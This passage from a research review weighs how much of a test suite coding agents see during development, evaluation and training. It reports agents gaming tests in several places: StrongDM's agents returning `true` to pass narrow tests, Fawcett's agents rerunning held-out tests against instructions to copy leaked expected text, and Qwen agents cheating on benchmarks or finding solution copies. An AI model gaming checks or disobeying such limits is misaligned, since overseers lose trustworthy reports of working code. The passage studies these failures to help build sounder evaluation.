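Better testing may also account for only part of the gain. The original model's median failed run on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. In one task with 20 listed requirements, the original model passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the other 16 because it had put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the specification required. A reward for every satisfied check could teach such thoroughness even if the agent could read the tests.

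The study has no group trained with visible tests, so it can't show what hiding them contributed. Mehta and colleagues say that hidden graders are common in this kind of training, and that theirs are unusual for their itemised requirements and reward formula. If so, the original model had probably trained with hidden graders too, and it still tested too narrowly.

In an earlier Surge AI study, which Mehta and colleagues cite, training a model on office work, with no software tasks, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Some of what these agents learn may therefore be a general habit of finishing long jobs.

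### Training with feedback from tests

To isolate the effect of hiding tests, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks and show the tests to only one copy. Nobody seems to have published that experiment for coding agents, but two related studies varied the feedback a model received during training.

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama models on programming-contest problems with public and private tests. After a failed attempt, the model saw which public tests it had failed, with their inputs and expected outputs, and could try again up to twice. It never saw the private tests, but the reward depended on them too. A trainer can therefore give an agent some tests to work with and still use hidden ones to discourage it from copying the expected outputs it has seen.

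The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 17.2% of the validation problems after this training, compared with 12.2% after training without the feedback. Part of that difference may come from what the feedback told the model about each problem, not from better habits. A separate comparison on the test problems is more useful here because it scored each model both with feedback between its attempts and with three independent attempts:

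| Model | Without feedback, before training | Without feedback, after training | With feedback, before training | With feedback, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 40.1% |

Both models learned to use feedback. The smaller one got slightly worse without it, while the larger one improved with or without it. These are old models working on short problems, so the result is only weak evidence that an agent can come to depend on tests it won't always have.

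Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern on real repositories when they trained their repair agent for ExecCritic. During training, the agent received the output of one fail-to-pass test but never its source. A correct repair earned a reward of 1.0 if the agent needed feedback. In the full version, a correct first attempt earned 1.5. They then tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, using tests written by their trained test agent for feedback:

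| Training of the repair agent | Solved on first attempt | Solved after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No test feedback | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Test feedback, no bonus for a correct first attempt | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| Test feedback and the bonus | 68.3% | 72.6% |

Without the bonus, training with feedback made first attempts about two points worse. Tao and colleagues suggest that the bonus discourages an agent from leaving a solution incomplete until feedback arrives. The differences are small, but they suggest that trainers may be able to teach an agent to use tests without making its unaided work worse.

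Trainers can also change what the agent sees partway through a task. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) had agents write their own checks from the task description, then let them read the official tests. They thought agents needed this access because the tests were so strict that passing them would otherwise be very difficult. Before scoring, they restored the original test files in case the agent had edited them.

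Training a small model on 704 of these runs raised its success rate at writing tests that reproduce reported bugs from 0.72% to 4.48%. Models trained on three earlier datasets reached at most 1.45%. But Zhu and colleagues included test-writing tasks in the training, so the improvement may have little to do with when the agents saw the official tests.

### When training rewards a lucky guess

Hidden tests could also teach an agent to guess what they check. In the music player example, reinforcement learning would favour an attempt that happened to match the exact error message the tests require over one with an equally sensible message.

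In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks in the SWE-bench format, had tests that rejected a reasonable fix. Two AI models first looked for test assertions that might reject a correct fix. For each suspicious assertion, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, then ran the tests on it.

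The true share may be somewhat lower. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspicious assertions without knowing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both found that neither the issue nor the repository specified the required detail.

Many of the faulty tasks do little harm in training because the model never solves them. GRPO, the training method, compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns only when their rewards differ. The harm comes from faulty tasks that the model solves occasionally. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of 512 original tasks, these supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts the model could learn from.

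One such task, from the pandas data library, was to make a function warn users who passed JSON text directly to it. The task description didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the original developer's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, and the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four of the others failed only because of the wording.

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, which was 0.25 here because two of the eight attempts succeeded. Before scaling, those two were 0.75 above average and the other six were 0.25 below it. The update made the developer's sentence more likely and penalised four attempts that had added a warning in different words.

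To see whether such tasks matter overall, Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 original tasks or on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The runs' scores overlap on each benchmark, so the differences of 2.4 and 2.7 points are uncertain. Still, training on the original tasks produced no gain on SWE-Bench Pro. On a separate set of development problems, the models trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% and then fell to 48.0%, while those trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%.

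That decline would fit with the models learning unhelpful details, but it could also have come from the audit replacing some impossible tasks with hard ones that the model could sometimes solve. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects, and they didn't measure whether the models guessed more often.

Hidden tests can also reward wrong code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran 873 patches that had passed their tests in one training set and compared each with the reference fix. On inputs that the issue described, 169 behaved differently, and AI reviewers judged 60 of those (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of such errors in their own data and saw no clear change in benchmark scores, though the benchmark's tests may miss the same errors.

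Many models search for a solution even when none is available. *Coding or Cheating?* calls this a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answers.

The Surge AI tasks should require less guessing because their specifications list edge cases, exact interfaces and output formats. This may help explain why training with hidden tests worked so well there. But it also gave the agent little reason to practise recognising the incomplete requests that real users usually write.

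### What agents gain by asking

A developer given the pandas task could ask which wording to use, and might learn that any clear warning would do. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much such questions help coding agents. They used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details needed for the repair. They tested agents with the full issue, with the short version alone, and with the short version plus a simulated user who had the full issue and could answer questions.

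When Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agents that details were missing and required them to ask, every model did better than with the short version of the issue alone, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

The stronger agents also asked more useful questions. Claude Sonnet models usually explored the repository first and asked about what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not solve more tasks.

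A separate experiment let the agents decide whether to ask. Each issue was either complete or shortened, and the instructions encouraged questions to varying degrees:

| Model | Didn't ask about a shortened issue, mild encouragement | Didn't ask about a shortened issue, strong encouragement | Asked about a complete issue, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
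| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Without such encouragement, the models almost never asked the user questions. When Qwen 3 Coder received a shortened issue about two-digit years in dates, it recalled what it could of the relevant standards, assumed the existing cutoff year was wrong, and chose a rule that turned out to be right. A hidden test scores that guess the same as an answer obtained from the user.

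Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some training methods discourage questions, but they didn't compare methods. Their simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it answered promptly, knew which files needed changing and never lost patience. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask questions more readily, as Sion and April's testing agent did.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a guess passes the hidden tests 25% of the time, and an answer from the user would raise that to 90%. If the training environment has no user, guessing earns an average reward of 0.25 and stopping to ask earns nothing. If the trainers add a simulated user and subtract 0.1 for each question, asking earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A question increases the average reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.1, so the penalty also discourages questions that the repository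 already answers.

### A direct test of the training question

An experiment on hidden tests would need to separate what the agent sees from what earns the reward. As in the earlier two-set design, each task would have a set A that the agent might see and a set B that it never sees. Researchers could train four copies of the same model:

| Copy | What the agent gets during training | What decides the reward |
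|---|---|---|
| 1 | The specification | Set B |
| 2 | The specification and pass-or-fail results from set A | Set B |
| 3 | The specification and the full source of set A | Set B |
| 4 | The specification and the full source of set A | Set A |

Comparing copies 1 and 3 would show what agents learn from working without tests. Comparing copies 3 and 4 would show how much of the risk comes from rewarding an agent for passing tests it can read. All four copies should still be able to see the older regression tests, as a developer would.

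After training, every copy would attempt the same new tasks, some with visible tests and some without. Some requests would omit a necessary detail that a simulated user could supply. Researchers would record how many planted faults each agent's own tests caught, how often the agent broke existing behaviour, and whether it asked for the missing detail. They would also examine a random sample of successes and failures without knowing which copy produced them, to avoid the main weakness of the Surge AI examples. Each copy would need more than three training runs, because Zhang and colleagues' results still overlapped with three.

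If training with hidden tests teaches careful checking, copy 1 should write better tests than copy 3 on the new tasks, even when both can see set A. If it mainly teaches guessing, copy 1 should fill in missing details without asking, and repeating the training with complete specifications should reduce the difference between the two copies.

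## How developers choose how much to disclose

Developers have to decide what to show their agents without waiting for someone to run that experiment, and they have more options than showing or hiding the whole test suite. The table below compares six, assuming that the tests cover both new and existing behaviour and that the agent has no other tests to run.

| What the agent gets | Names and interfaces | Exact meaning of the request | Protection of existing behaviour | Signal that the work is done | What the agent can fit its code to |
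|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full source, which it can edit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it changes the tests | Every input and expected result; it can also rewrite the tests |
| Read-only source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every input and expected result |
| A visible subset | For the part shown | For the part shown | For the part shown | Partly; other tests may still fail | The inputs and results in the subset |
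| Test names with pass or fail | Only what the names mention | Only what the names mention | Yes | Yes | Whatever the tests can observe, plus any values in the names |
| A bare verdict | No | No | Barely; a failure could be old or new | Yes | Very little; it can only guess and try again |
| Requirements only | If the documents state them | If the documents state it | No | No | The documents, including any test cases they repeat |

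Developers can also combine these approaches. For example, they could give an agent a full interface contract and only a pass-or-fail verdict, so it knows which names to use and when to stop without seeing any test input.

### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how a three-person StrongDM team has worked since July 2025 under rules that forbid people to write or review the code.

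The agents made little progress until the team added tests. They then began to take shortcuts, such as returning `true` to pass a narrow test. They could also rewrite any test stored with the code.

The team therefore turned to scenarios, each describing something a user does from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase. A language model judges the outcome. The team calls its score satisfaction:

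satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all observed runs through the scenarios

Scoring by the fraction of runs that would satisfy the user suits software whose behaviour varies from run to run. Much of StrongDM's software varies this way because it contains agents. But an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and 980 of the 1,000 runs would satisfy the user. The 98% score could mean 20 scattered failures, or one scenario that fails every time. If that scenario is removing a former employee's access, the software isn't safe to release. McCarthy gives no passing threshold and doesn't say whether some scenarios count for more.

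StrongDM's AI team built working copies of services such as Okta, Slack and Google Drive so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, explains that agents wrote the copies from the services' public documentation, aiming for full compatibility with the client libraries that programmers use to connect to the real services. Those libraries provide an independent check on the copies. Without one, a mistake in the copy of Okta could become a requirement for everything the agents built to work with it.

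McCarthy compares the scenarios to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers withhold to test a finished model, and Willison compares them to an outside testing team. But Willison also reports that agents ran the scenarios constantly during development. If the results guide the next revision, the scenarios work more like callable hidden tests and become less independent with each use. McCarthy doesn't explain how much an agent learns when a scenario fails, so it's hard to place StrongDM in the table.

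McCarthy's account also doesn't include a comparison with software built any other way, so it shows only what one team believes works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that a company making security software has decided to treat human review as an obstacle. StrongDM itself says validation replaces code review, so the scenarios and the model that judges them must catch everything a reviewer would have caught.

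The approach may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on model use for each engineer. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. However, the figure covers all the agents' work, not just the scenarios.

### A check that returns only pass or fail

BackendForge normally gives agents a detailed contract but no access to its hidden tests. In an extra experiment, Guo and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Pro call a tool that built its service and ran the full hidden suite. The tool reported either a pass or the broad phase in which the service failed, such as build, startup or tests. It didn't reveal which test had failed or why.

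With the tool, the agent completed seven of the 56 tasks, including the two it had completed without it. If the tool made no difference and gains and losses were equally likely, all five changes would go in the same direction about one time in 16. The gain is therefore probably real, but it comes from a single model.

The other 49 tasks still failed, and the agent sometimes gave up. After its ninth failure on a personal finance task, it decided it had tried everything it could think of and submitted the service, although it had tool calls left. Guo and colleagues call this run representative but don't report how many others ended the same way.

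An agent that learns only whether its service passed or failed can easily run out of ideas. The hidden suite has about 141 tests per task, and a service that fails 20 of them gets the same response as a service that fails one. An agent could fix 19 faults without seeing any sign of progress. It knows the service is still wrong but has no clue where to look.

A slightly more detailed response from the tool might help. It could return the category of a failure, such as validation or authorization, without revealing a test. Guo and colleagues already sort failures this way. The tool could also return the number of tests passed, so the agent could see whether a change had helped. *Building to the Test* proposes trying such counts, limiting how often an agent can run the tests, and giving a verdict only at the end, but its experiment didn't include these measures.

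The tool also ran the same tests that decided the final score. An agent that sees so little is unlikely to have fitted its code closely to those tests, but scoring the services on a separate set of tests would show whether it had.

### When failure messages reveal the answer

A developer can hide the test files and still give away their contents by returning the normal output of a test run. Suppose the agent in the music player example raises an error with the message "no unit given: '90'". The test program would print something like this:

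```
AssertionError: assert "no unit given: '90'" == "missing unit in duration: '90'"
```

The agent can copy the text on the right and pass on its next attempt, without ever opening the test file.

Fawcett (2026), in *Rebuild Dossier*, found this kind of leak while testing a tool for rebuilding web applications. The agents worked from descriptions that left out the text of the pages, so the required wording appeared only in the held-out tests. The agents were told to run those tests once, at the end. In seven of the nine valid runs, they ran the tests at least five times, and all seven runs passed. In the other two, they followed the instruction and failed because their pages contained placeholder text.

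Nine runs are too few to establish much from that pattern alone, but Fawcett also reproduced the leak. Running the tests on an incorrect page printed the full text the page should have contained. Fawcett's automatic leak detector missed this in eight of the nine runs because it searched the output for the test folder's name, not for expected results.

The agents that disobeyed scored better, but those that obeyed had no fair way to pass because the descriptions left out text they needed. Fawcett added that text, and all eight valid runs in the next batch passed. According to a later correction to the paper, this filled the gap but did not seal the tests. Agents still ran them two to five times, and errors about missing modules still revealed file names.

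Sealing the tests means filtering their output and enforcing any limit on the number of runs. The tests also have to run somewhere the agent can't inspect. Otherwise the agent's `parse_duration` function could save the hidden inputs to a file for the agent to read afterwards.

### How much the verdicts can leak

Each call to a test with *k* possible outcomes gives at most log₂ *k* bits of information. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

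In the Microsoft experiment with the data table, each of the 222 tests returned its own pass or fail. One run of the suite could therefore carry at most 222 bits. The busiest agent ran it 114 times:

114 × 222 = 25,308 bits

If the failures from BackendForge's tool fall into the three phases named above, each call has four possible outcomes, three kinds of failure and a pass, and so gives the agent at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The agent that stopped after nine failures had received at most 18 bits.

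The true amounts are lower because an agent can predict many of the results. If a test has a 95% chance of passing, its result carries about 0.29 bits of information on average. If all 222 tests were that predictable, a run would carry at most 64 bits, and less if the same tests tended to fail together.

However, these limits cover only what an agent learns from verdicts, not what it learns from test names, which can matter far more. One test in the Microsoft experiment had "cell height is 34px" in its name, so an agent that saw the name would know the required height before its first attempt. Without the name, an agent that knew only that the height was a whole number from 1 to 64 would need about 32 attempts on average, because each failed attempt would rule out only one number.

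A name's usefulness also depends on what the agent already knows. The Microsoft agents could read the original table's source code, so they could have found the height there. An agent with only a short written request might have had no way to learn it except from the name. The usefulness of a failure message that prints the expected result depends on the agent's knowledge in the same way.

The limit also doesn't show how an agent will use the information. Eighteen bits are far too few to build a lookup table of expected results, but the agents that put the table's features in a demo page didn't need stored answers to get nearly perfect scores.

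### Looser visible checks during training

Small leaks matter more in training because a model may attempt the same task many times. The reward also carries information about the hidden tests, even if the agent never sees a test result while it works. An all-or-nothing reward carries at most one bit per attempt, while a reward equal to the fraction of 100 tests passed has 101 possible values and can carry almost seven bits. Over many attempts, training can teach the model an arbitrary detail, such as the exact wording of the pandas warning.

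In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to build and repair web pages, and tried to limit how closely it could fit its work to the tests. While working, the agent could run a check that covered a rotating subset of the design measures at relaxed thresholds. The hidden grading applied all the accepted measures at stricter thresholds chosen for the task, and also used model judges.

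In a hypothetical case, a visible check accepts text with a contrast ratio of 3 to 1, while the hidden grader requires 4.5 to 1. The agent could use the check to find text that is very hard to read, but a page that passed could still fail the grader.

Choubey and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and hidden results on the measures that both checks used. A rising gap suggests that the model is learning to satisfy the visible check specifically. The gap's trend matters more than its size, because looser thresholds could produce a gap before any training.

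The paper reports that the model's overall design score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.630 to 0.795 on familiar kinds of task and from 0.598 to 0.700 on kinds withheld from training. Designers preferred its pages to the original model's in 60% of 400 comparisons on the withheld kinds. The visible–hidden gap reached 0.06 on familiar tasks. Choubey and colleagues attribute this gap to the check being available throughout training.

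But they didn't train a model with a fixed subset, with every measure visible, or with no visible check, so we can't tell from the results whether rotation helped. It's also unclear how much the subset rotated, because the paper describes it as rotating but recommends changing it every epoch (each pass through the training tasks) as a future improvement.

Hidden graders can also be gamed in ways they don't measure. A page can score well for consistent spacing by using the same gap everywhere, even though this makes it hard to see which items belong together. Choubey and colleagues had a second measure that would catch this, but it failed their own reliability tests, so they couldn't include it in the reward.

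*The Verification Horizon* reports that an automated review found signs of fitting to visible tests in 30% of a Qwen model's training attempts. Those attempts succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the model overall, so fitting to the tests didn't seem to help, although the model may have done it more on harder tasks, which would also lower the success rate. Finding a copy of the solution was much rarer, at 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts succeeded 72.3% of the time. Trainers therefore have a stronger reason to block access to solutions than to hide every test.

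### Everyday development, evaluation and training

The right choice depends on what the developer needs from the tests. Some of the advice for each setting comes from experiments, and some is still practitioners' judgement:

| Setting | Advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday development | Let the agent read the tests but not change them | Experiment: Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access |
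| Everyday development | Keep some end-to-end scenarios outside the codebase | Judgement: McCarthy reports no comparison |
| Evaluation | If agents need feedback, return only a verdict | Experiment with one model: Guo and colleagues measured a gain, but didn't compare richer feedback |
| Evaluation | Remove expected results from failure messages | Small experiment: Fawcett reproduced the leak |
| Training | Remove unclear tasks and monitor agents for shortcuts | Experiment: *The Verification Horizon* reports results with both safeguards |
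| Training | Rotate the visible checks and watch the visible–hidden gap | Judgement: Choubey and colleagues measured the gap but didn't test either practice separately |

In everyday development, the user wants working software and doesn't need to rank agents fairly. Read-only tests work well here because the agent keeps all four kinds of information. The user can make up for the lost independence by reviewing the code or trying a few cases the agent hasn't seen. The less code the user plans to read, the more unseen cases they need, so StrongDM's scenarios make more sense for its team than for a developer who checks every change.

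An evaluator needs scores that are comparable across agents, which favours hiding the tests of new behaviour and stating every requirement they check. If agents can run a hidden test, the evaluator should allow them all the same number of runs, because an agent that can run a test 100 times has a different task from one that can run it twice. The evaluator should also use different tests for the final score.

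A bad test used in training can do lasting harm because the model may carry what it learned into other work. Checking that the tests match the instructions is therefore at least as important as hiding them. When the Qwen Team filtered out unclear or mismatched tasks and monitored the agents' behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.
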